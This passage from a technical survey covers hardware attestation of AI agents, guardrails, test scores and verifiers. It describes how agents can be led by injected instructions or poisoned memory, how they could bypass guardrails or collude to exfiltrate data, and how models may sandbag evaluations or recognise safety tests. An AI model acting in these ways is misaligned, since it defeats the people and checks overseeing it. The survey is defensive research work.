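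Llama Guard also ran outside the enclave. The wrapper sent it each text through the outside service OpenRouter, so the enclave attested the code that made the call but not the classifier's weights. The wrapper can check that it has reached the genuine service, but not whether the provider behind that service has substituted a smaller or quantized classifier, which would leave m unchanged. Jin and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether to trust such services. A developer could close this gap by serving the classifier on attested hardware that also measures its weights. Rules like AgentSpec's are easier to attest because they can be part of the measured wrapper.

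Another weakness of the demonstration on Telegram, a messaging service, is that its commitment covers the response but not the input. A developer could take "Yes, that is safe" from a harmless conversation and present it, with its valid proof, as the answer to a question about mixing medicines. A user should therefore insist on the full Hash(x, r). The agent's summary in the chat also includes the line "tee_verified: true", but any bot could type that, so only the signed document counts as evidence.

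The most serious technical risk comes from loading the agent after the measurement. If the private agent can run arbitrary commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail, for instance by sending unchecked text straight to the part of the wrapper that requests signatures. Mifsud's Java prototype had a similar problem, because its HSM would authenticate any hash it received.

Jin and colleagues propose accepting only prompts, not executable code, as the private part. Developers would then have to put any special tools in the public wrapper, which some will not want to do. The researchers also recommend that users require a guardrail that the research community considers good practice, since few users can judge one themselves. They warn developers not to advertise a valid proof as a proof of safety.

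### What belongs in an agent's measurement

In Proof-of-Guardrail, a developer can replace the whole private agent between two questions without changing m. A customer who wants to know more about the agent has to decide what to measure. Measuring three files was enough for the original chat program, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its prompts, its tools, its memory of earlier sessions, the text it retrieves and the remote services it calls. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that an attacker can inject text into the prompt, steal credentials or abuse tools without changing the underlying model.

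Data can matter as much as code. The transfer rule depends on a list of family members, so the list needs the same protection as the rule. Suppose the agent keeps this list in its memory, reads an email in which someone claims that Bob is the user's brother, and adds him. The next transfer to Bob goes through without the user's approval, although the model, the guardrail and the rule all match their measurements.

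*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a minimal check made just before each run. The check compares the agent's model, tools and system prompt with the versions recorded at set-up, and blocks the agent from starting if any of them differ. ATI is a simulation, and it does not measure the program files, the container or the host. The comparisons produce no signed report, and they run in the same process as the monitor, so an attacker who controls that process could skip them.

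*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) presents a more complete system called Omega. It runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine, because starting a separate machine for each agent took about 18 seconds. Omega also does not remeasure everything for each request.

1. At start-up, it measures the platform and checks the GPU's report. The user verifies this evidence once and agrees on an encryption key with the platform.
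2. When an application first runs, Omega measures the agent's code, model, adapters and policy, and stores the digests in protected memory.
3. After each run, it measures the user's input, the user's policy and the result. The new report combines these with the stored digests and a nonce.

Reusing digests saves time but leaves a time-of-check gap, because Omega does not defend against an attacker who compromises a component after the check.

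Omega runs agents at a lower hardware privilege level than the software that enforces the policy, so even an agent that can execute commands cannot change the guardrail's memory. This would address the bypass risk in Proof-of-Guardrail. Agents also have no direct network access, so every call to an outside tool goes through the policy check. A policy might allow an agent to use only a market-data tool.

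Using these designs, a customer could ask a supplier for the following evidence.

| Part of the agent | When it changes | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper, guardrail code and rules | With a new release | Measurement at launch |
| Model and classifier weights on the supplier's machines | With a new version | Measurement on loading |
| System prompt and local tools | Between runs | Digest at the start of each run |
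| Long-term memory | During and between runs | Record of every change, with its source |
| User input and retrieved text | At every step | Digest in the log |
| Tool calls | At every step | Log of the call, the guardrail's decision and the result |
| Remote tools and models | At any time, without notice | Log of what the agent sent and received; the code stays outside unless the remote service has its own attestation |

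The supplier can keep a prompt private by publishing only its digest. The customer can then check whether the prompt has changed, but not whether the original was acceptable.

Omega encrypts the long-term memory and numbers its entries with a counter that cannot go backwards, so the cloud provider cannot secretly restore an older version. These protections do not help with the email about Bob, because the agent itself stored the false information. A log that records where each entry came from would at least let an auditor trace the mistake.

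The OpenAI migration shows why somebody must also review planned changes. Rewriting a program always changes its digest, so a mismatch would not have looked suspicious. If the team had recorded the new digest as the reference value, the version without the monitor would have passed attestation. Before approving a new version, the team should test that the monitor still receives events. The measurement should also cover alert settings, since an agent can silence a monitor without changing the monitor's code.

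### Evidence for each action

A log of an agent's actions is weak evidence if the same software performs the actions and writes the log. A hardware report alone is also incomplete, because it does not show whether anybody authorised a payment. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) combines a hardware report with a signed record of what the agent did, who authorised it and what the outcome was. The software hashes the outcome with the verifier's nonce, and a TPM signs that hash and its own registers, one of which holds a digest for the model.

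Sokolov tested four cases. The verifier accepted a correct report and detected a changed model digest, an old report and a false outcome attached to a valid report. The experiment used an emulated TPM and a made-up digest instead of a real model, so it tested only the protocol's logic.

The signed record also does not prove that the model produced the outcome. An auditor usually cannot confirm this by repeating the step, because a model's output is often partly random. The auditor has to rely on the measured software to record the model's real output.

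*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that instead attests an agent's behaviour at regular intervals. It is for agents on supercomputers that many research groups share. An attacker might hide instructions in a shared data file, and an agent that reads the file would act on them with its user's full permissions.

AEGIS gives each agent a profile of the files, servers and tools it may use and the amount of data it may send. A program on each machine records the agent's requests to the operating system and regularly sends signed evidence to a central verifier. If the agent has violated its profile, the verifier can have it slowed down, suspended or stopped. The verifier also compares agents with one another to detect violations that involve several agents. For example, one agent might copy secret data to a shared folder and another might send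 it out, although each looks harmless alone.

With evidence collected every second, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack in the test, typically in under a second. The limits alone caught 75% of attacks, and adding patterns from known attacks raised this to 100%. An attack with an unfamiliar pattern could therefore escape if it stays within the limits. AEGIS also reacts after the action, so some data may already be gone, whereas a guardrail that checks each call first can stop the action. The design assumes that the attacker starts without administrator access, since an administrator could interfere with the program that collects the evidence.

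### The objection about intent

Otsuka and colleagues object that a TEE protects the integrity of code but not of intent. If an agent follows instructions hidden in a web page, the evidence remains valid, and attestation cannot distinguish this agent from one doing what its user asked.

The objection is correct, but a guardrail does not always need to detect intent. The transfer rule stops a payment to a stranger whether the agent has misunderstood its user or is obeying an attacker. Attestation is useful here because it shows that the rule was in force. It helps much less when whether an action is right depends on its purpose. An agent with permission to email the company's accountant might send a customer's file because the accountant needs it, or because a hidden instruction asked for it. A rule about recipients would allow both, and a classifier might not distinguish them.

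Otsuka and colleagues suggest researching how to involve a person in the most important decisions without slowing everything else down. AgentSpec's `user_inspection` already does this for individual actions. But the person can judge only what is on the screen, and an agent controlled by an attacker may describe a payment falsely. The measured wrapper should therefore display the amount and account number from the tool call, not the agent's summary of it.

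## Attesting test scores and other model properties

A guardrail checks individual actions, but a customer choosing a model also wants to know how it behaves in general, such as how often it answers correctly or produces abusive text. The digest of the model's weights does not provide this information, because two models with unrelated digests may behave almost identically, and changing one weight changes the digest whether or not it changes any answer.

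Suppliers publish test scores, often in a model card, a short document they write themselves about a model's purpose, training and results. A customer can repeat the test if both the weights and the test are public. Otherwise, the customer needs evidence that somebody ran this test on this model and obtained this score. Property attestation supplies that evidence.

### From configurations to properties

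The idea of attesting properties began with ordinary computers. Sadeghi and Stüble argued in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (2004) that a party asking for attestation rarely cares exactly which software a machine runs. A bank, for example, may want to know that a machine keeps its programs strictly apart, which several operating systems could do. If the bank has to approve each configuration separately, it will probably approve only the most common ones and exclude customers who use Linux. Evidence that identifies the exact software also gives attackers a precise description of it, and changes with every security update.

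Their solution adds a third party that evaluates configurations and signs certificates linking a digest to a property. Suppose it certifies the chat program and a later version with a security fix:

c41d → sends no message before the key exchange ends

d80b → sends no message before the key exchange ends

A customer who asks for this property can accept either version. With a zero-knowledge proof, the supplier can show that it runs a certified version without revealing which one. Ideally the trusted hardware would determine the property itself, but Sadeghi and Stüble considered this difficult, if not impossible, so the customer relies on the evaluator's judgement. If somebody later finds a bug in c41d, the evaluator has to revoke its certificate. Short expiry dates would help, but the paper calls them an unsatisfying solution.

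In *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004), Haldar, Chandra and Franz proposed checking the program on the machine itself. Ordinary attestation first establishes that the machine runs a trusted version of a language virtual machine, such as the JVM. The remote party then sends code that tests or monitors a program, and the virtual machine runs this code and signs the result. Bechtold noted in *Property-based Remote Attestation* (2005) that both approaches avoid revealing the machine's detailed configuration.

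One prototype by Haldar and colleagues was a runtime monitor for a file-sharing network. It checked that a machine announced its own address and that any file it offered existed. Sending 5,000 messages took about ten seconds with or without the monitor. The other served a project that searches for large prime numbers on volunteers' computers. The server sent each computer a test of speed and arithmetic accuracy, then used the signed results to decide what work to assign. Neither prototype had trusted hardware, so the evidence depended on the operating system.

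### Laminator's signed measurements

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to machine learning. It runs four kinds of measuring program inside Intel SGX enclaves.

| Program | What it reads | What its signed claim covers |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Training data | How an attribute is distributed, such as the share of women |
| Training | Training data, model design and settings | Which model this training produced |
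| Metric | Model and test data | Accuracy, fairness, or accuracy on inputs altered to mislead the model |
| Inference | Model and input | Which output the model gave |

For fairness, the metric program might compare how often a model rejects loan applications from two groups. If it rejects 30% of men and 36% of women, the difference is 0.06. The program then signs that number with the digests of the model and the test data. An accuracy claim has the same form:

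"accuracy" ‖ H(model) ‖ H(test data) ‖ score

The system produces and checks a claim as follows.

1. The enclave's measurement covers the measuring script and the libraries it uses.
2. The script hashes each input file while reading it into protected memory, which closes the time-of-check gap.
3. The script computes the result and puts a hash of it in the enclave's signed report.
4. The verifier checks the report and looks up the enclave's measurement in a list of approved programs, which states what each program may claim.

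The last check is essential because anybody could write an enclave program that always prints "accuracy 99%". The hardware would sign its report too.

Claims that share a digest can form a chain. If an accuracy claim and an inference claim contain the same model digest, the customer knows that the model with this score produced this output. An outside body can also certify that the test data suits the purpose.

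The overhead was small for long tasks, at no more than 0.35% for training and testing. However, the largest model had only 14.7 million weights, and everything ran on a CPU. The overhead was proportionally much larger for single predictions. The smallest model took 0.75 ms to make a prediction, and attesting it added 29.67 ms, about 40 times as long.

Duddu and colleagues suggest attesting a signing key once and using it to sign each prediction, which cuts the added time for this model to 0.88 ms. Their table lists the overhead of this method as 0.17% to 1.17%, but the overhead calculated from the times in the same table is 17% to 117%. For the larger models, most of the remaining overhead comes from hashing the model again for each prediction. A server that keeps the weights in protected memory could hash them only once.

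### A chain from model to score to answer

A supplier may refuse to give an auditor its weights, and the auditor may refuse to show the supplier its questions, because the supplier could train the model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) solves this by having both sides send their encrypted material to a TEE.

In each of their three protocols, the TEE first creates a fresh encryption key and attests this key together with its own software. The other parties then check this evidence before they encrypt anything with the key.

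1. **Prepare.** This step is optional. The supplier sends the full model, and the TEE quantizes it and hashes both versions. It publishes a signed statement that one came from the other, then returns the smaller version to the supplier.
2. **Audit.** The supplier sends the model, and the auditor sends the test's code and questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated area from which neither the model nor the test code can tamper with the measurements. It then publishes the score and a statement that identifies the model and the test.
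3. **Inference.** The TEE loads the model for users and shuts down if its digest differs from the audited one. A user sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a statement that links the model, prompt, answer and score.

The prepare and audit statements go into a transparency log. The inference statement goes only to the user, encrypted, and the user can decide whether to show it to anyone else. In the earlier example of quantization, the 16-bit model had the digest b8c2 and its 4-bit copy 35f0. With further invented digests, the chain might be

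```
prepare      b8c2 → 35f0
audit        35f0, test e4d7 → score 51.4%
inference    35f0, prompt 90ab → answer 1c6e, score 51.4%
```

The user starts from the last line, finds the audit of 35f0 in the log, and checks that e4d7 is a test the auditor and regulator agreed on.

The test returns a single combined result, which limits how much of the model a dishonest auditor could extract. A supplier can repeat an audit only if the auditor sends the test again, so the auditor can stop the supplier from running the test many times and publishing the best score. If chance typically moves a score by one point, the best of ten runs would be about 1.5 points too high on average. A supplier that holds the test data, as in Laminator, could publish the best of many runs without anybody noticing.

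The published pseudocode for the audit signs the digests of the model and the test but leaves out the score, although the paper's text includes the score in the signed statement. If a team copied the pseudocode exactly, somebody could publish a genuine signature beside a false score. Adding the score to the signed data fixes this.

### What an attested audit costs

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, quantized to 4 bits, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU tests general knowledge, XSum tests summarization, and ToxicChat tests whether a model produces abusive text. For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model on two ordinary CPU servers and the 16-bit version on a GPU.

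| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary CPU, 4 cores | Ordinary CPU, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Similarity to reference summary | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

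The prices per token give these ratios:

enclave to ordinary CPU: 5.80 ÷ 2.61 ≈ 2.2

enclave to GPU: 5.80 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 48

ordinary CPU to GPU: 2.61 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 21.7

The attested audit cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference. The paper's conclusion gives the prototype's ratio as 21.7, but that is the ratio for the ordinary CPU.

The enclave itself was only 10% slower than an ordinary server with the same number of cores. It cost about twice as much because it needed a larger machine, and the rest of the difference comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU. At 1.84 tokens per second, writing 500 summaries of 38 tokens each takes nearly three hours, while the GPU could do it in about a minute and a half.

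The accuracy gap is probably smaller than it appears in the table. MMLU questions are multiple choice, with answers A to D, and some replies contained no readable choice. The enclave scored 51.4% with these replies counted as wrong and 57.4% with them excluded. For the GPU, the paper gives both 54.6% and 58.9%, apparently for the same two methods. If so, the real gap was 3.2 points with unreadable replies counted as wrong, or 1.5 with them excluded, instead of 7.5. With 500 questions, chance can move a score by about four points in either direction.

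An attested score must therefore identify the scoring code as well as the questions. The audit protocol does this by hashing both.

By November 2026, auditors had used a similar method on a commercial model. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports tests of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in a TEE with an NVIDIA H100. In one test, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute and the benchmark developer MLCommons used private questions from MLCommons. In another, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The TEE ran in Google's cloud, so the secrecy of the questions depended on the hardware preventing Google from reading them.

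### Hashing records in any order

Training data, unlike most test data, may be too large to fit in protected memory. The Pile, a common dataset, takes up more than 800 GB. The training software leaves such a dataset on an ordinary disk and reads records as it needs them, usually in random order.

Hashing the whole dataset before training would leave a time-of-check gap, because the machine's owner could change a record on the disk after it is hashed and before the software reads it for training. The software could instead hash each record as it reads it for training. But a running hash like the one in a TPM register depends on the order of the records, so the verifier would need a different reference value for each possible order, or six values for just three records.

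Chantasantitam and colleagues solve this in PAL\*M with an incremental multiset hash. A multiset is a collection in which order does not matter but repetition does. The method turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers together, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime q:

MSH = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n) mod q

Here dᵢ is record number i, and h is a function that turns a record and its number into a value below q. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, and the software has to store only one running product.

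Take three records and the small prime 97, with these invented values:

h(d₁ ‖ 1) = 12, h(d₂ ‖ 2) = 35, h(d₃ ‖ 3) = 50

If the software reads them in the order 1, 2, 3, it computes

12 × 35 = 420, remainder 32

32 × 50 = 1,600, remainder 48

If it reads them in the order 3, 1, 2, it gets the same result:

50 × 12 = 600, remainder 18

18 × 35 = 630, remainder 48

If the machine's owner replaces the second record with one whose value is 41, the result is 12 × 41 × 50 = 24,600. This leaves a remainder of 59, and the verifier rejects it.

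The hash includes the record's number because otherwise the owner could swap records without changing the product. An attacker who controls the order of training data can affect the finished model, including how fairly it treats different groups. Suppose the software requests record 1 and receives d₃, then requests record 3 and receives d₁. It hashes d₃ ‖ 1 and d₁ ‖ 3, which gives new values, say 77 and 20. The product is now 77 × 35 × 20 = 53,900, which leaves a remainder of 65.

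With a prime as small as 97, an attacker could easily find false records that also give 48. PAL\*M uses a 2,048-bit prime, which makes this infeasible.

The method works only if the software reads every record exactly once. For a task that uses part of a dataset, the researchers suggest a Merkle tree, which needs about 20 steps to check one record out of a million. PAL\*M can also attest that a multiset hash and an ordinary digest came from the same dataset, which a verifier needs when the publisher provides only an ordinary digest.

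### What PAL\*M attests and how much time it adds

PAL\*M extends Laminator's approach to language models. It covers dataset preparation and statistics, training, fine-tuning, quantization, testing, single answers and whole chat sessions. For each task, the evidence combines the name of the operation, a challenge, and digests of the inputs and outputs. When a GPU does some of the work, the evidence also includes the GPU's report.

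The PAL\*M prototype used an Intel TDX virtual machine with 128 GB of memory and an NVIDIA H100. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and used three newer models with about 4 to 8 billion weights for other tasks. They compared each task with and without PAL\*M's measurements on the same TDX machine, so the results do not include the slowdown from TDX itself.

The paper reports a headline overhead below 11% for common operations, calculated as a share of the new total time. This gives a lower percentage than dividing the added time by the original time. The table gives both percentages. Its rows on training, fine-tuning, testing and datasets show results with the multiset hash.

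| Task | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Share of total time | Added to original time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Quantizing Llama 3.1 8B | 773.8 s | 812.9 s | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| Training GPT-2 | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Testing Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 11.2% | 12.6% |
| Chat session with Llama 3.1 8B | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 11.4% | 12.8% |
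| Preparing a dataset | 236.1 s | 378.6 s | 37.6% | 60% |
| Computing dataset statistics | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 42.5% | 74% |
| Single answer from Llama 3.1 8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 66.4% | 198% |

Testing and chat sessions are common operations, so the headline figure slightly understates the overhead for Llama. The two smaller models stayed below 11% in both tasks. For single answers, the overhead share was 46% for Gemma 3 4B and 55% for Phi-4-Mini.

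The dataset tasks are slow because the multiset hash takes about 2.5 ms per record, however little other work the record needs. Counting an attribute takes less than 4 ms per record, while fine-tuning Llama takes 311 ms, so the hash hardly affects fine-tuning time. The supplier has to do the dataset tasks only once and can reuse the evidence whenever it uses the dataset.

For a single answer, hashing the 15 GB model takes most of the added time. In the chat session, this hashing is done once for 50 prompts.

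When the dataset fitted in protected memory, as all the datasets in the experiments did, ordinary hashing added less than 0.5% overhead to the dataset tasks. It is therefore the better choice for datasets of similar size. A version of the multiset hash based on elliptic curves cut the measurement overhead by 47%, but its running time depends on the data, which could leak information, so the researchers recommend it only for public datasets.

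### What the formal proof covers

Chantasantitam and colleagues checked PAL\*M's protocol with Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks by an attacker who can read, change and replay any message on an untrusted channel. They modelled datasets in protected memory and on disk, each with public and secret outputs. For all four combinations, they proved that secret keys do not leak and that an attacker cannot forge evidence. They also proved that accepted evidence identifies the software the virtual machine started with, and that the reported output came from the stated operation and inputs.

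The formal model treats "run the operation" as one correct step, so it does not check PAL\*M's Python code, where a bug could still produce a wrong score. It also assumes that the hash functions, signatures and hardware are sound. It treats the virtual machine and GPU as a single trusted unit, so the proof does not cover an attack that switches the GPU after start-up.

The researchers assumed in Tamarin that two different sets of records cannot have the same hash. They proved this separately by hand, assuming that nobody can find a collision in the multiset hash. The Tamarin model also reads records in numerical order, so the security of random reading depends on the handwritten proof.

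*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) describes EVOLVE, a later system that addresses part of the gap between approved software and what it does when it runs. EVOLVE brings proofs of execution from small devices to confidential virtual machines. A monitor in the virtual machine's firmware checks where the AI program writes and which functions it calls indirectly. The monitor sets EXEC flags like the one in APEX and ties them to the inputs and outputs, so a verifier can confirm that the requested operation produced the result. The paper reports negligible overhead.

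### When a genuine score misleads

An attested score can be accurate but of little use to the customer, for example because the test was too easy. Duddu and colleagues stress that attestation shows which computation took place, not whether it was correct. Their example is differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its data. Evidence that a supplier used this method does not rule out a bug that leaks the data anyway.

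The supplier may also have trained the model on the test questions. The best defence is to keep the questions secret, as the audit protocol does. For a public test, Laminator could help, because it can attest anything a Python script can compute. A script could count the test questions that appear in the training data, although it would find exact copies more easily than rephrased ones.

A model may behave differently during a test. Schnabl and colleagues cite research in which models deliberately underperformed in evaluations, and a model could also recognise a safety test and behave better than usual. The chain of digests would still be intact, because the same weights were used in the test and in deployment. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to train a model to recognise a particular test, but the model may still recognise a test from the style of its questions.

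Signed answers offer a partial remedy. If the audited model gives a user a harmful answer, the user can show a regulator the signed statement linking the answer to the model and its score. The supplier cannot then blame another model, and the regulator has evidence that the audit missed something. This helps only after the model has given the harmful answer, and only if the user reports it.

Instructions can also change a model's behaviour. The ToxicChat test used an instruction to be a helpful assistant, but a supplier's system prompt may be quite different. In PAL\*M, the evidence for a test covers the weights, tokenizer, test data and result but has no separate entry for a system prompt. A customer should ask the supplier to run the test with the prompt it uses in service and to include that prompt's digest in the evidence.

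Another difficulty is that the prepare protocol allows the supplier to audit a quantized copy and serve the full model. Schnabl and colleagues describe the audit of the copy as a valid approximation, but the evidence that the two models behave alike is limited. In a separate comparison that ignored unreadable answers, the 4-bit version scored 56.2% on MMLU and the 8-bit version scored 57.5%.

The results for toxicity are even less certain. The 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit versions gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic replies to 500 prompts. The researchers suggest that quantization may have little effect, but these counts are too small to show it. With 12 toxic replies in 500, the true rate could plausibly be between 1.4% and 4.1%. A GPU with a confidential mode can run the full model, as PAL\*M's tests did with Llama 3.1 8B, so a supplier with such hardware has little reason to audit a quantized version instead.

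Somebody also has to vouch for the test. Duddu and colleagues name two roots of trust, the hardware's maker and the bodies that certify datasets and measuring programs. In the audit protocol, the auditor and regulator agree on the test, and a customer who cannot see a secret test has to rely on them. Sadeghi and Stüble wanted misconduct by such a third party to be detectable. An auditor could make detection easier by publishing each test when retiring it. Anyone could then compare the test with the digest in the log, read the questions and judge how meaningful the score was.

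## Checking the evidence and tying it to the connection

Measurements, signed traces and attested scores are useful only if somebody checks them properly. The customer also has to know that the evidence comes from the machine at the other end of the connection. In 2026, several deployed systems turned out not to guarantee this.

### Who checks and who decides

Birkholz and colleagues divide the work into more roles than prover, verifier and relying party. Here is one way to fill them for the chat service.

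| Role | Task | In the chat service |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The supplier's server |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware | Intel for the processor, NVIDIA for the GPU |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | An independent rebuilder |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and signs a result | A service that the customer chooses |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The customer's software |

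The verifier's owner writes a policy on which evidence is acceptable, and the relying party's owner writes a policy on what each result permits. An attacker who can edit either policy doesn't need to forge evidence, so both policies need as much protection as the reference values.

The result can reach the customer in two ways. In the passport model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to every customer. In the background-check model, the server sends its evidence to the customer, who forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result.

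A passport saves work because one check serves many customers. But if the verifier issues a result at 12:00 that is valid for an hour, and an attacker replaces the chat program at 12:01, customers will keep accepting the server for another 59 minutes. With a background check on every new connection, the next customer would detect the replacement if the server had measured it. The drawbacks are that the verifier must always be available and that every customer receives the raw evidence, which describes the server's software precisely.

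The background check is the better choice for a small service with few customers. The customer can also run the verifier on the same machine as the relying party. If the supplier runs the verifier, the customer must again trust the supplier's word, unless the verifier first attests its own software to the customer.

### The verifier's checks in order

For a confidential virtual machine with a GPU, the verifier can work through the evidence like this.

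| Step | What the verifier checks | What a failure may mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Signature chain | The signature on the report, and each certificate up to the maker's root, including whether the maker has revoked any | Somebody forged or altered the report, or the maker no longer vouches for the key |
| 2. Freshness | The server returned the verifier's own nonce in time | The server resent an old report, or the network is slow |
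| 3. Firmware version | The processor's security version meets the minimum | The operator skipped an update, so a known flaw may be open |
| 4. Measurements | The logs replay to the signed registers, and each value has a match among the reference values | The code has changed, or nobody registered an update |
| 5. Debug mode | It is off | The host may be able to read the protected memory |
| 6. GPU evidence | Each GPU has a valid report, approved firmware and confidential mode switched on | Part of the model runs on an unprotected GPU |
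| 7. User data field | The field matches the expected nonce, GPU report and public key | The evidence belongs to another key, GPU or request |
| 8. Decision | All the checks passed | The verifier signs a result with an expiry time, or a refusal with the reason |

The verifier checks the signature first because every other field is an unsupported claim until it does. It checks the firmware version before the measurements because flawed firmware might report false ones. Steps 2 and 7 often share a single calculation, like the one that gave 7b3d in the earlier GPU example.

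Checking GPU evidence may require a second service. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* evaluated Google Cloud machines that combine Intel TDX with NVIDIA H100s, using Intel's Trust Authority alongside NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. The verifier still has to check the link between the two reports in step 7.

Verifiers can have bugs too. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists security advisories from several vendors. One concerns Cocos AI, an open-source system for confidential AI, which could accept AMD evidence whose user data field was empty or missing. Another concerns Contrast, a system from Edgeless Systems that runs containers in confidential virtual machines. Contrast generated policies that did not detect every substituted software image. Normal use doesn't reveal either bug, because honest servers pass.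 A team should therefore test its verifier with bad evidence, altering or omitting one field at a time.

### A policy for a small service

Suppose the chat service runs in one TDX virtual machine with one GPU. The initial file system contains the chat program and its monitor, so RTMR2 covers both, and RTMR3 covers the model's weights. With invented values, the verifier's policy might be:

```
signature     chain to Intel's root, nothing revoked
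nonce         returned within 30 seconds
firmware      security version 7 or higher
MRTD          e0a4
RTMR0         90f3
RTMR1         77d2, or 1c95 until 14 May
RTMR2         b518
RTMR3         31b7
debug         off
GPU           chain to NVIDIA's root, nothing revoked,
              approved firmware and driver,
              confidential mode on
report data   H(nonce ‖ GPU report digest ‖ public key)
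result        valid for 10 minutes
otherwise     reject
```

These lines include all four kinds of constraint that Birkholz and colleagues describe. MRTD must equal one value, the firmware version must fall within a range, RTMR1 must belong to a set, and the report data must agree with other parts of the evidence. The last line is important because a server is untrusted by default. A policy that lists only forbidden values would accept anything its owner had not thought of.

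The nonce limits the age of the signature but not of the measurements. If the measured software also signs the time that passed between hashing the weights and signing the report, the verifier can estimate the age of that hash:

age = time since the verifier sent the nonce + time between measuring and signing

If the server hashed the weights 9 hours before signing and the answer takes 4 seconds, the hash is just over 9 hours old and would fail a policy with a 6-hour limit. The verifier relies on the measured software to report the 9 hours correctly.

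Nonces require a separate exchange for each check. A signed timestamp avoids this but needs a trustworthy clock, which many TEEs lack. A third method is to broadcast a new identifier to everyone at intervals and include the latest one in the evidence. This suits large fleets, but an attacker who delays the broadcasts can make old evidence look fresh.

### Updates and revocation

Each approved update changes at least one measurement, so the policy has to change before the servers do.

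1. The supplier publishes the new release, and the rebuilder computes its reference value.
2. The verifier's owner adds this value to the policy beside the old one.
3. The supplier restarts its servers with the new release, a few at a time.
4. The owner removes the old value.

If the supplier skips ahead to step 3, honest servers fail their checks. This is a common problem with automatic updates. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on Keylime, an open-source attestation system that uses TPMs and IMA, in which unexpected operating-system updates set off false alarms. The same experiments found five ways to evade detection, so a system that raises no alarms may still be compromised.

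Forgetting step 4 is more dangerous, because a supplier or an intruder could then reinstall an old release with a known bug and still pass. The sample policy avoids this by giving the old RTMR1 value an end date. If an update fixes a serious flaw, the owner should bring that date forward, even if servers that are slow to update go offline.

Boot measurements are harder to keep current because they depend on firmware from other companies. Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* argues that nearly every enterprise machine can produce these measurements but that no infrastructure exists to verify them. A supplier that uses few hardware models can at least record the values on a clean machine after each firmware update.

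A hardware maker may also revoke a certificate, for instance because a signing key has leaked. A verifier that fetches current revocation lists will detect this at its next check, but a customer who holds an earlier result may not find out until that result expires. Keylime can shorten this delay because its verifier sends out a revocation notice as soon as a machine fails a check.

### How often to attest again

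A virtual machine's launch measurements stay the same until it restarts, so requesting attestation every minute mostly returns the same values with new signatures. Repeated checks can reveal a restart with different software, a revoked certificate or firmware that has become outdated. They reveal a change to running code only if something on the machine measures that code again.

The interval between checks should therefore depend on how often the machine takes new measurements and how quickly a revocation has to take effect. If the server rehashes its weights every six hours, checking just after each rehash gives the verifier as much information about the weights as checking every minute. But if customers must stop using a revoked server within ten minutes, the verifier has to check at least every ten minutes.

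Checking 200 servers every ten minutes means 200 × 144 = 28,800 checks a day. If network faults spoil one check in 10,000, the team will get about three false failures a day. It should request new evidence before the old result expires, to leave time to try again.

The customer's software should close a long-lived connection when the server's latest attestation result expires. Otherwise, a server that passed once could stay connected for weeks.

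### When a check fails

Birkholz and colleagues distinguish three ways a check can fail. The evidence may not satisfy the verifier's policy, the result may not satisfy the relying party's policy, or the verifier may be unreachable. They suggest giving a failing machine less access, taking it out of service or marking it for repair, and the right response depends on which check failed.

| Failure | Suitable response |
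|---|---|
| No reply, or no verifier | Try again, open no new sessions, and stop when the last result expires |
| Firmware slightly out of date | Raise an alarm and set a deadline, or withhold keys if the flaw is serious |
| Unknown measurement | Withhold keys, send no data, and compare the value with the release records |
| Bad signature, debug mode on, or wrong user data | Stop at once and keep the evidence for investigators |

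Withholding keys protects only what the server has not yet received. A server that has already decrypted the model still has the weights in memory, so the owner also has to cut the server's connections and replace any key it could misuse. If the monitor's measurement failed, the customer should treat the monitor's verdicts since its last successful attestation as unproven.

Stopping a machine remotely is difficult if malware controls it. Birkholz and colleagues describe a hardware watchdog, a protected timer that restarts the machine unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results showing that the machine is healthy. Restarting is sensible for a chat server but could be dangerous for a device that controls a motor, so such a device needs a safe state to enter first.

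### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

TLS is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on keys and the server presents a certificate for its name. The certificate identifies the service but not the software it runs. Attested TLS adds attestation evidence so the client can check the software too.

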